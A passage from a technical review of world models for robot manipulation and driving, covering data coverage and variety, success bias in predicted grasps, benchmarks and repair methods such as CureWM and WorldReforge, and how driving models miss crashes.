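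Whether the data covers enough therefore depends on which agent will use the model. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with DreamerV3. One agent learned by acting in an environment, and a second, identical except for its random starting weights, learned from the first agent's complete recordings without acting. In a simple maze, the first agent reached the goal and the second failed. The places along the first agent's final path appeared a median of 650 times in the recordings, compared with about 55 for the second agent's path.

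The researchers attribute this to a lack of correction. A policy trained in imagination learns to exploit errors in its world model, and the two agents' models have different errors. When the first agent acts on an error, it records what really happens, which corrects the model. The second agent never gets this evidence about its own model's errors, so its policy can lead it into places the first agent rarely visited. The same pattern appeared in many of their 31 tasks, and training only on the later, more expert recordings made the problem worse.

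Letting the second agent collect a small amount of its own data usually fixed the problem. Adding about 10% was generally enough to match the first agent. A version that collected data only when the model's error on the agent's own path was unusually high needed an average of 5.7%. This data helps because it covers the mistakes that this agent makes.

### Why random actions explore so little

Random actions favour no outcome, but they may not produce very varied data because the movements mostly cancel out. After n steps of equal length in random directions, an agent is typically about √n step lengths from where it started, so 100 steps take it only about 10 step lengths away.

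Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, measured how far an agent ranged in each recording from a simulated world of two rooms, 64 units wide. The two points farthest apart in a recording were about 10 units apart on average when the agent chose a new random direction at every step, and 28 units apart when it tended to keep going the same way.

The problem is worse when the agent has to handle an object. In *PlayPolicy* (He, Dou et al., 2026), a real robot hand with 22 joints had to turn a cube to a requested orientation. A policy that imitated a short session of aimless human play, without knowing the requested orientation, came within 0.4 radians (23 degrees) in 20.9% of trials. Random joint movements never came that close. Turning a cube takes coordinated contact between several fingers, which they almost never produce.

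Even so, random data can be good enough to learn the dynamics of simple movement. Sobal and colleagues found that planning with a world model held up better than most other methods as random recordings replaced good ones. They started every recording at a random position, so the many short walks could together cover both rooms of the test environment. This is easy in a simulator, but a real robot's recording can't start with a cup already slipping from its gripper.

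The choice of movements matters as well as the states they reach. He and colleagues compared two policies trained to imitate human play, one that always made the same movement in a given situation and one that sampled from several plausible movements. In simulation, the first covered 87.6% of the cube's possible orientations and the second 98.8%. For transitions between orientations, the figures were 55.4% and 84.2%. A dataset can therefore cover most states but lack many of the transitions between them. He and colleagues expect the wider range of transitions to give a better world model, but they haven't yet compared models trained on the two datasets.

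Sobal and colleagues tested the effect of missing transitions more directly. About 35% of their ordinary recordings included a trip through the door between the two rooms. They made a second dataset of the same size, 3 million steps, in which the agent never used the door. The agent still saw both rooms, but the planner's success rate fell from 80% to 34%. (A method without a world model succeeded every time with either dataset, so the recordings did contain enough information to solve the task.)

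### Exploration can be too broad

Curiosity-driven exploration is less aimless than random actions, but it can collect a lot of data irrelevant to the task. Chen and colleagues trained agents on recordings from an explorer that sought out states where an ensemble of models disagreed. These recordings generally helped agents that could not collect their own data. On two hard tasks, making a four-legged robot run and moving an object to a target, they worked much worse than recordings from an agent pursuing the task. For the running robot, an explorer rewarded equally for novelty and task progress produced better data than one rewarded only for progress.

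*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) explains that a curiosity reward based on raw prediction error keeps sending the agent back to random events. The slippery maze tile would keep attracting this agent after thousands of crossings, even though the model had nothing left to learn there. One alternative is to reward the reduction in error, which disappears once further practice stops helping.

The practical problems of uncertainty-driven collection may be greater on real robots. Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) decided against it in *PlayWorld* because the world model would have needed frequent updates as data arrived, and the changing signal could have made the robot's behaviour unstable and hard to monitor. Instead, they used a vision-language model (a network that processes images and text) to suggest tasks from images of the table, such as sliding a carrot towards a container, and a robot policy attempted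 them. Unfamiliar wording made the policy less predictable, and the researchers used this deliberately to get more varied contact with the objects. The robot could collect data for up to eight hours without supervision.

### Broad data for the tokenizer

New recordings of a task can't help much if the tokenizer still reconstructs the task's images inaccurately. Hansen and Wang compared their tokenizer with four existing ones, which other groups had trained on far larger datasets. The table shows how accurately each reconstructed images from 10 familiar tasks and the 10 unseen ones.

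| Tokenizer | Parameters (millions) | Familiar tasks (dB) | Unseen tasks (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on MMBench2 | 102 | 38.3 | 17.3 |
| The same, with balanced tasks | 102 | 38.9 | 17.1 |
| The same, fine-tuned on all 20 tasks | 102 | 39.7 | 38.0 |
| Wan 2.1 | 127 | 36.5 | 36.6 |
| SD-VAE | 84 | 33.3 | 32.4 |
| Cosmos | 106 | 32.8 | 32.7 |
| DC-AE | 323 | 31.5 | 32.2 |

Each of the four existing tokenizers scored about the same on both sets. The most likely reason is the breadth of their training data, though the designs differ too. Size doesn't explain the similar scores, because SD-VAE is smaller than Hansen and Wang's tokenizer and lost less than 1 dB on the unseen tasks, and Wan 2.1 uses the same number of values per frame as theirs. Narrow data helped on familiar tasks, where Hansen and Wang's tokenizer was about 2 dB better than Wan 2.1. After fine-tuning on the new recordings,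 their tokenizer was the most accurate on both sets.

However, accurate reconstruction does not guarantee accurate rollouts. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) measured both for several video models. Encoding and decoding the real frames produced at most 4% as much squared error as the rollouts, so most of the error came from predicting the future. Shuffling the actions raised the error by 62% to 102% on familiar kinds of data, but by only 20% to 26% on unfamiliar kinds. A broadly trained tokenizer may correct the walls of an unseen maze while the dynamics model still uses the actions too little.

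### Variety against volume

Coverage depends on more than the amount of data. Across Hansen and Wang's 200 training tasks, the number of frames per task was a weak predictor of failure. Given one task where the model ignored the actions and one where it didn't, picking the task with fewer frames as the failure was right only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For tasks with diverging rollouts, the figure was 53%. A measure based on distances to the nearest examples did better, at 81% and 73%.

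This weakens the simplest version of their claim but may not contradict the claim itself. A pendulum looks much the same in every recording, so a few minutes may cover it, while an Atari game may need many hours. But the finding makes the success of rebalancing harder to interpret, because rebalancing corrects differences in frame counts, which hardly predict where the model fails.

Yin and colleagues tested the effect of data variety on a real robot while holding the amount of data constant. They fine-tuned the same video model on six hours of either successful demonstrations, free play by human operators or play by the robot itself. They then had each version predict clips of various events and measured how much the predictions differed visually from the real video.

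| Training data | Success | Missed grasp | Slip | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations, 6 hours | 0.084 | 0.080 | 0.090 | 0.086 |
| Human play, 6 hours | 0.086 | 0.071 | 0.088 | 0.080 |
| Robot play, 6 hours | 0.082 | 0.066 | 0.078 | 0.074 |
| Robot play, 30 hours | 0.071 | 0.064 | 0.072 | 0.076 |

For missed grasps, replacing demonstrations with robot play cut the error by about 18%, and five times as much robot play cut it by only another 3%. For successes, the data source made little difference and the extra hours helped more. More demonstrations helped only slightly overall. The scores cover the whole image, so they don't directly measure how often a model got the outcome right.

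Human play was also varied, but the model trained on it was the worst at estimating the success rates of 18 robot policies, and its predictions were often blurry. Yin and colleagues suggest that the variety in human play didn't match how the policies behave. The robot's own play was closer to that behaviour, and the model trained on it predicted success rates that had a correlation of 0.88 with the real ones.

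*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge et al., 2026) makes a similar comparison at a larger scale with DreamZero, a model that generates a video of the future and the robot's actions together. One version was trained on 500 hours of varied recordings, and another on 500 hours of 70 tasks repeated many times with the objects in similar positions. On simple pick-and-place tests, the version trained on varied recordings completed 50% of the task on average, and the other completed 33%. These scores measure the robot's behaviour, so they are only indirect evidence about predictions, but the paper reports that most of DreamZero's failures begin with errors in the generated video.

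There is also good evidence that volume alone can help. Bateman and colleagues trained one world model on 150 expert recordings from Four Rooms, a simple maze, and another on 300,000 recordings of the same kind. The model trained on 150 recordings predicted the expert's usual movement whatever action it received, while the other responded almost perfectly to the action. More data from the same source can increase coverage if the source occasionally does something unusual. If the expert makes a certain turn once in 1,000 visits to a junction, 150 visits will probably not include it, while 300,000 will include it about 300 times. No amount of data would help with a turn the expert never makes, unless the model can generalize from other junctions. Bateman and colleagues suggest that today's large video models may respond only moderately to actions because they still have too little data for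 this purpose.

Collecting more data brings diminishing returns, even from a varied source. When He and colleagues increased the robot hand's play from half an hour to five hours, the model's average error in the cube's rotation over 50 steps fell from 35.0 to 28.4 degrees, with most of the improvement in the first two hours. Even the best model's error was only about a quarter lower than the 38.6 degrees obtained by predicting that the cube would not turn at all.

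Adding variety without adding data can also hurt, because it leaves fewer examples of each situation. *WoMAP* (2025) trained a world model to help a robot find objects, and varied the number of scenes in a simulated kitchen while keeping the number of recordings constant. With 100 or 200 recordings, success fell as the number of scenes rose, but with 500, more scenes tended to help. In *EgoVerse* (2026), by contrast, robots learned to fold clothes from human recordings, and extra scenes helped most when data were scarce. The results may differ because *EgoVerse* trained policies rather than world models.

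Some kinds of variety in the training data make little difference. *WorldForge V2* (2026) fine-tuned two existing video models to follow a given camera path, using the same number of examples each time. For one model, training on eight scenes instead of one raised accuracy only from 18.96 to 19.03 dB. One scene may be enough to learn the geometry of a moving camera because it is the same in every scene, whereas the effect of a push depends on the object and the point of contact.

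Useful variety can also come from different tasks. *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments* (2025) pretrained a model on recordings from many environments, leaving out the two collections most similar to the test environments. The test was to estimate how well various policies would perform. For a simulated two-legged walker, pretraining still cut the error from 88 to 54 on one set of recordings and from 141 to 116 on another. For a simulated cheetah, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

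Hansen and Wang worked only with simulated tasks, so the robot results from Yin and colleagues are important support for their claim. Their other limitation is harder to dismiss. They trained a single size of model, which cannot show that coverage matters more than size. In Ye and colleagues' tests, a version of DreamZero with 14 billion parameters completed 50% of the task, compared with 21% for one with 5 billion parameters trained on the same varied recordings. That is a larger difference than the one between varied and repetitive data. The smaller model was more prone to visual hallucinations, which then led the robot to take the wrong actions. (The two versions started from different pretrained video models, so size may not be the only cause.)

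## Why do robot world models turn failed grasps into successes?

The robot play data in Yin and colleagues' study improved predictions of missed grasps because it contained many missed grasps. Most robot datasets contain few, because researchers usually record demonstrations for a policy to imitate and so tend to leave out failed attempts. Papers call the resulting tendency to predict good outcomes success bias, optimism bias or happy-path bias.

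Yang and colleagues describe the bias as a product of two factors:

p(video | image, action) ∝ p_prior(video | image) × p_residual(video | image, action)

The first factor is the probability of a video given only the starting image, and the second corrects it for the action. In the earlier example of 1,000 grasps, 98% succeeded, so the first factor gives odds of success of 49 to 1. If the robot receives commands that are certain to miss, and the second factor cuts those odds tenfold, they are still 4.9 to 1. The model therefore shows a successful grasp in 83% of its videos, even though it responds quite strongly to the action.

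### Commands designed to fail

Yang and colleagues' benchmark, MiraBench, tests for this bias by giving a model the first image of a successful recording along with altered commands. One alteration halves the hand commands from 40% of the way through the clip. Others open the hand while it carries the object, run the hand's movements ahead of the arm's, shake the arms during contact, bend the wrists by 0.8 radians (46 degrees) or make the arm overshoot by 30%. Models that take text instead of motor commands get a sentence describing the same fault. A vision-language model then judges whether the predicted video still shows success.

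The table shows seven of the 12 model configurations in the benchmark. DreamDojo is a robot world model pretrained on videos of people, and its GR1 versions were further trained on recordings of a humanoid robot succeeding at its tasks. The last three are general video generators that take text as input.

| Model | Normal tasks completed | Failures preserved |
|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo, 2 billion parameters | 14% | 49% |
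| DreamDojo-GR1, 2 billion | 92% | 23% |
| DreamDojo, 14 billion | 18% | 13% |
| DreamDojo-GR1, 14 billion | 92% | 13% |
| Wan 2.1, 14 billion | 58% | 87% |
| Happy Horse | 96% | 56% |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | 100% | 36% |

Further training on successes made the smaller DreamDojo much better at normal tasks and much worse at showing failures, as one would expect if the data cause the bias. However, a model that rarely completes any task will also rarely complete one after a faulty command, so some of the original 49% may reflect a general inability to complete tasks. The same applies to Wan 2.1, whose clips human annotators rated physically plausible only 7% of the time in a pilot study.

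The larger DreamDojo completed only 18% of normal tasks, yet the judge marked 87% of its clips with faulty commands as successes. These scores are hard to reconcile if both count completed tasks. The judge may partly be measuring how closely the altered clip resembles the normal one.

MiraBench also assumes that every altered command would fail in reality. Xu and colleagues executed similar alterations in a simulator, at various strengths, and 1,196 of 1,680 attempts still succeeded. Even at full strength, overshooting caused only 8 failures in 56 attempts. Their robot and tasks differed from MiraBench's, so these rates don't apply to it directly, but some of the predicted successes that MiraBench counts as errors may be correct. One of MiraBench's text instructions describes a hand that overshoots "before correcting its position to grasp it". The benchmark is therefore less reliable for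 estimating how often models hallucinate success than for showing that predicted outcomes often stay the same when the commands change.

### The arm is right and the object is wrong

Duan and colleagues' benchmark, WorldOracle, avoids this problem by comparing each prediction with a real recording of the same commands being carried out. Its 335 recordings show two kinds of robot, as well as human hands, picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. In the recordings where people operate the robots, about 40% of the attempts fail. A vision-language model checks the predicted end of each attempt against statements such as "the green cup is grasped by the gripper".

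The researchers also scored how closely the predicted arm and object followed their real paths, on a scale from 0 to 100. In the first 30 seconds of recordings from one robot, a model called IRASim scored 78.8 for the arm but 29.1 for the object. The smaller Cosmos 3 model, Nano, scored 89.4 and 45.4. All seven models in the study scored higher for the arm than for the object. The commands largely determine where the arm goes, so a model can draw the arm correctly without predicting any contact.

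On the check of physical outcomes for the same robot, the best model scored 72.5 in the first 30 seconds and the other four scored between 51 and 56. For a rough comparison, a model that always showed success would be right about 60% of the time if each check were scored only as success or failure. These models had trained on recordings from the same robot in which about 20% of attempts went badly, so including some failures in the training data is not enough.

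The outcome score counts both false successes and false failures. In one example, the real robot closed all the drawers, but the model predicted that one would stay open, even though it predicted the arm's motion almost correctly. A low score is therefore evidence that the model predicts contact poorly, and success bias is only one form of that problem.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Happy Path*, measured object motion directly. They simulated grasps with small errors in position, angle or timing, and about half of the test clips involved a failure. They tracked points on the object and the gripper through 16 predicted frames (about one second) and measured the average distance in pixels between the predicted and true positions. Their baseline was a copy of the first frame, in which nothing moves.

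| Prediction | Object error | Gripper error |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the first frame | 9.38 | 9.47 |
| DreamDojo | 9.57 | 9.54 |
| LingBot-VA | 9.60 | 9.63 |
| Cosmos 3 Edge | 8.40 | 7.42 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 9.07 | 5.87 |
| Cosmos 3 Super | 8.63 | 6.32 |

The best pretrained model's object error was only 10.4% lower than the copy's, and two models did worse than the copy. Cosmos 3 Nano fits the pattern from WorldOracle, with a gripper error 38% lower than the copy's but an object error only 3% lower.

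On the gripper, DreamDojo and LingBot-VA also did worse than the copy, which suggests that they weren't following this robot's commands at all. In DreamDojo, the inputs the researchers added for these commands start at zero and have no effect until further training. The Cosmos results are therefore better evidence about contact.

The object error also includes some camera motion. Up to six of the ten tracked points come from a camera on the robot's wrist, and a stationary object shifts in that camera's image when the hand moves. The test is clearer in the one-third of clips where the object itself moved furthest, by more than 14 millimetres. In those clips, Cosmos 3 Nano had an error of 12.05, compared with 10.37 for the copy.

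### Altering a demonstration and executing it

Xu and colleagues built their repair, CureWM, from altered demonstrations like MiraBench's, but they first found out what each alteration does:

1. Divide a successful demonstration into approach, grasp, carry and place.
2. Alter the commands from a chosen moment, at several strengths, and leave the earlier commands as they were.
3. Execute each altered sequence from the original starting state and record whether the task succeeds.
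4. Fine-tune the model on the failures and the successes, together with its original data.

The model keeps its architecture and its loss, so the method works on models that other groups have already released.

In their main experiments, Xu and colleagues used Cosmos Policy, a model that outputs robot actions, future images and a value estimating eventual success. A value above 0.5 counts as a prediction of success. The tasks came from LIBERO, which has four suites of simulated household manipulation tasks. Xu and colleagues added 242 failures and 580 successes from the LIBERO-Goal suite to 2,000 official recordings. They compared the model trained on this combined set with a baseline that had the same amount of extra training on the official recordings alone.

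Each cell in the table shows the baseline figure followed by the CureWM figure. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success receives a higher value than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Test suite | Failures scored as successes | Successes scored as failures | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | 80% → 30% | 31% → 38% | 0.50 → 0.74 |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 64% → 48% | 36% → 35% | 0.52 → 0.63 |
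| LIBERO-Object | 54% → 37% | 57% → 59% | 0.47 → 0.59 |
| LIBERO-10 | 3% → 3% | 99% → 99% | 0.48 → 0.49 |

The altered demonstrations used for training came only from LIBERO-Goal, so the improvements on the Spatial and Object suites show some transfer to other tasks. The 30% on LIBERO-Goal comes from the best of four training runs, which averaged 38%.

The test is only partly independent of the training data. Its demonstrations differ from the ones the researchers altered for training, but most of them appear unaltered in the official data, and only 53 of the 484 test failures came from demonstrations that the model had never trained on.

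### Lower optimism can be plain pessimism

On LIBERO-10, the baseline gave nearly everything a low value. It therefore scored only 3% of failures as successes, by far the lowest rate in the table, but it also scored 99% of successes as failures.

One likely reason is that the model's value target for a successful attempt is 0.99ⁿ, where n is the number of steps left. This target falls below 0.5 when more than 68 steps remain, even if success is certain, and LIBERO-10 consists of long tasks. A lower threshold would reduce the false alarms, but it wouldn't separate successes from failures any better. The AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, and it stayed near 0.5.

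Subtracting the same amount from every value would reduce a model's optimism without improving its comparisons between actions. Xu and colleagues produced a similar effect by labelling all the altered demonstrations as failures, including the 580 that had succeeded. The resulting model scored 10% of the failures in its training data as successes, compared with 17% for CureWM, but its average value for successful actions was only 0.15.

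The value gap is the average value of successful actions minus that of failing actions from the same situations. With CureWM, it rose from 0.003 to 0.282 on LIBERO-Goal. Together with the AUROC, this shows that CureWM did more than lower its values.

The model could still have used a shortcut, such as treating every bent wrist as a failure. To check, the researchers compared successes and failures that had the same type of alteration at the same strength. The average AUROC within these groups rose from 0.54 to 0.71, so the model had learned something about which altered attempts fail. But for bent wrists, the share of successes scored as failures rose from 35% to 68%, and for shaking during contact, the AUROC didn't improve.

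### Why a policy's own failures helped less

A policy's own mistakes would be a more natural source of failures. Xu and colleagues ran the released policy for 8,000 episodes and obtained 238 failures, 62% of them on just two tasks. They trained one model with 140 of these failures and another with 140 failures from altered demonstrations. The number of failures per task, the 580 altered successes and the amount of training were the same for both models.

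| Added failures | Average value, failing actions | Average value, successful actions | Value gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (official data only) | 0.594 | 0.597 | 0.003 |
| Policy's own failures | 0.545 | 0.559 | 0.014 |
| Altered demonstrations | 0.463 | 0.587 | 0.124 |

The policy's failures lowered the values of failing and successful actions by similar amounts, so the model mainly became more pessimistic. The altered demonstrations lowered the value of failing actions by 0.131 but that of successful actions by only 0.010.

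The likely explanation is the matched pairs discussed earlier, because a model can't learn their outcomes if it ignores the action. An altered demonstration begins with the same scene and commands as a success, so only the later commands can explain the different outcome. The policy's failures rarely allow such a clean comparison. For 69 of the 140 failures, there was also a success from the same starting state, but the two always differed from the first action. A model can then associate failure with other features of the attempt and lower its values more generally.

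The comparison favours altered demonstrations because the researchers made the test failures with the same kinds of alteration. A test on new policy failures might narrow the difference. Xu and colleagues also point out that the two sets differed in the type and timing of failures. The shared beginnings may therefore not be the only cause, and the result doesn't show that policy failures are useless.

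Training on failures can also harm a model that controls the robot. In RoboCasa, a simulator of household tasks, Cosmos Policy opened a drawer in 28 of 30 attempts before training on altered grasps and in 17 of 30 after 5,000 steps of it. The model learns to output the actions in its recordings, including the faulty ones. When the researchers removed failed actions from the part of the loss that trains this output, successful cabinet door closings rose from 23 to 30 out of 30, but successful drawer openings rose only to 20. Longer training on the original mixture brought drawer openings back up to 26.

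### A cup on a real robot arm

Xu and colleagues also tested CureWM on a Franka robot arm that picked up a cup and put it down elsewhere. They used Ctrl-World, a model that predicts video and has no value output. To decide whether a predicted video showed success, they compared its final latent with those of two real recordings, one of the successful action and one of the failing action:

s = distance to the failure − distance to the success

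A positive s means the prediction looks more like the success. The repaired model trained on 90 failed attempts, 24 altered attempts that had succeeded and 31 ordinary successes. The baseline trained for just as long, but only on the 31 ordinary successes. In two evaluations with a total of 30 failing actions, the baseline's predictions looked like successes 27 times and the repaired model's 10 times.

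Three people outside the project watched some of the videos without knowing which model had made them. For 15 failing actions, the majority saw success in 8 videos from a model trained only on successes and in none from the repaired model. They also judged five videos of successful actions from each model, and saw success in three from the unrepaired model and all five from the repaired one. The sample is very small, but it gives no sign that the repair made the model predict failure too often.

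The repaired model was trained on more than four times as many recordings as the baseline, so variety in general could have contributed. But adding the 24 altered successes to the baseline didn't help, and all 15 of that model's predictions in the first evaluation still looked like successes, so the failures more likely caused the improvement. The repair also seems specific to its task, because predictions for picking up a cube improved after training on failures with the cube but not after training on failures with the cup.

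### Simulated failures with extra supervision

Real robot failures are slow to collect and provide only a video and an outcome. Zhao and colleagues' method, WorldReforge, uses a simulator, which also records exactly where the object was and when the gripper touched it. They produced 62,125 simulated attempts with 96 objects by shifting the gripper, rotating it or changing when it closed. Only 13,577 of these attempts involve a failure, but they selected training clips so that 45% showed failures.

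They added two losses to the usual one. The first, Interaction Alignment, addresses the small share of the image in which contact happens. It averages the squared error only over boxes around the objects:

L = Σ M (ẑ − z)² / Σ M

Here ẑ is the model's estimate of the latent video, z is the true one, and M is the share of each latent cell that lies inside a box. If the boxes fill 2% of the image, an error inside them counts 50 times as much as it would in an average over the whole image. (For Cosmos 3 Nano, the researchers then multiply this loss by 0.17.)

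The second loss, Surface Correspondence, trains the network to follow particular points on an object. The simulator supplies up to 16 visible points in the first frame and their true positions in later frames. For each point, the method takes the network's internal features q at the starting position and compares them with the features f at every position x in a later frame. It then calculates a weighted average position:

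p̂ = Σⱼ wⱼ xⱼ, where wⱼ is proportional to exp(similarity(q, fⱼ) / 0.1)

A position with a similarity of 0.9 gets about 20 times the weight of one with 0.6. The loss is the typical distance between p̂ and the true position. If a bottle tips over, the features for a spot on its label have to move with the label. Neither loss is needed when the model makes predictions, so the method adds no computation at that stage.

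The next table separates the effect of the new data from that of the extra losses, using the object error in pixels.

| Model | Pretrained | New data only | New data and both losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 9.07 | 6.81 | 6.51 |
| LingBot-VA | 9.60 | 7.12 | 7.12 |
| DreamDojo | 9.57 | 11.81 | 11.62 |

The new training data alone reduced Cosmos 3 Nano's error by 24.9%, and adding the losses brought the reduction to 28.2%. In a smaller experiment, each loss alone reduced the error by about 3%, and together they reduced it by about 6%. On objects absent from the new training data, the total reduction was 35%. In the clips where objects moved furthest, the repaired model's error was 17% lower than the error from copying the first frame, whereas the pretrained model's error had been higher than the copy's.

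Failure data did not help every model. DreamDojo's object error rose by 21%, although its gripper error fell from 9.54 to 7.61. Its original errors were close to those from copying the frame, so it may have been predicting little useful motion. Once it began to follow the arm, it may also have predicted objects moving in the wrong direction, which produces a larger error than leaving them still.

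Zhao and colleagues also tested 100 pairs of clips that start from the same image but have different actions. For each pair, they subtracted one generated video from the other and compared the result with the difference between the real videos. Pretrained Cosmos 3 Nano had an error of 7.35, worse than the 6.06 for predicting no difference. It responded to the change of action, but often in the wrong way. Training with both losses reduced its error to 4.17.

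On real videos, the repaired Nano model had about 21% less squared error on ordinary robot recordings (a gain of 1.04 decibels) and about 14% less on recordings of failures (0.68 decibels), although it had trained only on simulated ones. Part of the gain may come from predicting the arm better, so it doesn't show that the model predicted real objects' motion correctly.

### What failed contact and steady holding contribute

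A dataset made only of failures would also be incomplete. Zhao and colleagues trained versions of Cosmos 3 Nano on equally large sets of clips. One set had only successful holding. In another, half the clips showed failed contact, in which the gripper had at least partly closed but had not secured the object. The table shows the object error on each kind of test clip.

| Training clips | Failed contact, gripper closed | Failed contact, gripper open | Successful holding |
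|---|---|---|---|
| Holding only | 12.78 | 7.21 | 7.09 |
| Half holding, half closed-gripper failures | 10.48 | 6.27 | 7.33 |
| Half holding, half open-gripper failures | 11.82 | 6.71 | 7.16 |
| Half holding, a quarter of each failure | 11.22 | 6.49 | 7.59 |

The model learns from failed grasps how an object slides, tilts or turns when the gripper touches it without taking hold. Training on closed-gripper failures reduced the error by 18% on similar clips. Even on clips where the gripper was open, it helped more than training on open-gripper failures, perhaps because a closing gripper produces more varied pushes.

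The model learns from successful holding that a grasped object stays with the gripper. The version trained only on holding had the lowest error on that test, though the others were at most 7% worse. A model trained mainly on failed contact might predict that the gripper drops objects a real robot would hold. Such errors would be the video equivalent of the false alarms in CureWM.

### Can the models rank robot policies?

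A main reason to repair these models is to compare policies without running them on real robots. A real-world comparison needs about 350 trials of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 60% and a 70% success rate at the usual 5% significance level. A world model can easily simulate that many trials, but extra trials don't remove the model's bias.

A simple calculation shows when the bias matters. Suppose the model turns a fraction h of real failures into successes and a fraction g of real successes into failures. A policy with a true success rate p then gets a predicted rate of

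q = (1 − g)p + h(1 − p) = h + (1 − g − h)p

If h and g are the same for every policy and add up to less than 1, a better policy still gets a higher predicted success rate. With h = 0.4 and g = 0, true rates of 60% and 70% become predicted rates of 76% and 82%, which are 16 and 12 percentage points too high but in the right order.

The ranking of policies can change if they fail in different ways. Suppose a policy with a 60% success rate fails by closing the gripper just beside the object, while one with a 70% success rate fails by stopping before reaching it. If the model turns half of the near misses into successes but shows every early stop correctly, the predicted rates are 80% and 70%, so the worse policy ranks higher. This is why it matters that matching success rates did not ensure faithfully simulated failures in the *WorldFailBench* experiments.

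The best result so far comes from *ProWorld* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), whose world model predicts the images from several cameras and the robot's own state, such as its joint positions. A policy uses these predictions to choose its next actions, and the model then predicts what follows, so after the first real observation the policy acts entirely inside the model. To reduce false successes, the researchers replayed successful grasps in a simulator with the hand moved to one side, kept the attempts that missed, and made them 10% of the fine-tuning data.

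The comparison covers 12 pairs of predicted and real success rates, one for each of three policies on each of four tasks. The rank correlation in the table uses only the order of the success rates.

| World model | Correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Ctrl-World | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| ProWorld without failure data | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| ProWorld with failure data | 0.95 | 0.94 |

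With the failure data, the correlation rose only from 0.93 to 0.95. This increase may be chance, because with 12 pairs the statistical uncertainty around 0.95 runs from about 0.83 to 0.99. The effect is clearer in the fitted lines. If p is the real success rate and q the predicted one, both in percent, the line was q = 18.4 + 0.76p without failure data and q = 10.5 + 0.82p with it. A policy that never succeeds in reality would therefore have a predicted success rate of about 18% without failure data and 11% with it.

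If the error rates were the same for all policies and tasks, these lines would mean that h fell from 18% to 11% while g rose slightly, from 6% to 7%. Failure data would then be useful mainly for judging whether a policy is good enough to deploy, and correlation alone would not show most of that benefit.

High correlations across several tasks can also exaggerate how well a model ranks policies. Some tasks are easier for every policy, so a model that predicts task difficulty correctly will have a high correlation even if it often misorders the policies within a task. Three policies give only three pairs to compare per task, or 12 in total. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned ProWorld on recordings from the same robot and tasks, so the result doesn't show that it could rank policies on new tasks. Yin and colleagues' result with 18 policies is useful support from a different robot and kind of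 training data.

Performance on human-operated recordings may be a poor guide to which world model to use. In WorldOracle, GE-Sim 2.0 was well ahead on recordings operated by people, but when a policy chose the actions, IRASim had the highest score for physical outcomes, at 62, and GE-Sim 2.0 scored 57. Ctrl-World scored only 27, which fits its weak correlation in Wang and colleagues' study. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) compared seven video world models using more than 324,000 generated rollouts paired with real robot executions, and found that staying consistent with the actions over long rollouts mattered more for judging policies than short-term visual realism.

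Xu and colleagues have not yet tested whether CureWM improves policy rankings, and using its repaired values to choose among candidate actions did not clearly improve task success. For now, the evidence supports using a model fine-tuned on the target robot and tasks to discard clearly weak policies. Policies that have similar predicted success rates, or that fail in different ways, still need to be compared on the real robot.

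## How can a driving model learn about crashes it never recorded?

Driving companies can't cause crashes to collect data, the way robotics researchers can make a robot miss a grasp on purpose. To teach driving world models about crashes, researchers have instead tried simulators, dashcam videos of other people's accidents, and video generated by other models.

### Why recorded danger ends safely

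Driving logs contain few crashes because crashes are rare and the people recording the data prevent most of those that would otherwise happen. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) points out that even the dangerous moments in the logs almost always end safely. This success bias is also called survivorship bias, after the mistake of judging a risk only from the cases that survived it.

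Suppose a fleet records 1,000 close calls. In 100 of them the car would crash if it kept going, but in 99 of those the driver brakes or swerves in time, so the logs contain only one crash. A planner needs the risk of a crash if the car keeps going, which is 10%. A model that ignores the car's path would put it at 0.1%. More logs of the same kind wouldn't correct this error, as with robot demonstrations that show only one action in each situation.

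### Half a second before impact

The survivorship paper measured the bias by testing two existing driving world models, Vista and GEM, on dashcam recordings of 100 real accidents. Each model received one image and the camera car's real path, but no information about how other road users would move. Predictions started about 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 seconds before the impact. Reviewers who couldn't see the models' names then decided whether each generated video contained a collision.

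Starting from an image half a second before impact, Vista generated a collision in 9 of the 100 scenes and GEM in 12. Both did so even less often from earlier starting points. A perfect model would also miss some collisions from two seconds ahead, because a single image doesn't show how fast the other vehicles are moving, but that uncertainty can't explain most of the misses at half a second.

In the most common type of miss, the camera car left its prescribed path, for example by slowing down. In another, the gap to the other vehicle stopped closing, either because both moved at similar speeds or because the scene froze. These two types accounted for nearly two-thirds of the scenes for both models. In the remaining misses, the other road user changed course or speed, or disappeared. In one Vista scene, a van vanished as it crossed in front of the car. Drivers in the training logs usually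 slow down, so the most common miss looks like action-ignoring hallucination, in which the model continues the scene in the usual way regardless of the path it is given.

### Bad driving in a simulator

Researchers can make a simulated car drive off the road as often as they like. *ReSim* (Yang, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) added 88,000 clips from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, to about 4 million clips of real driving from online videos and 85,000 from NAVSIM, a dataset that also records the car's exact path. The simulated clips made up about 2% of the total. In roughly half of them, a competent program drove the whole time. In the rest, that program drove for one second, then another took over for four seconds and drove badly, turning at random, forcing its way into another lane, or disabling the brakes and accelerating into the car ahead.

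CARLA's computer-generated images look different enough from camera images that a model trained only on simulated video works poorly on real roads. Yang and colleagues addressed this by training one network on both real and simulated video. The network learns what streets look like from the real footage and what happens after dangerous steering from the simulated clips.

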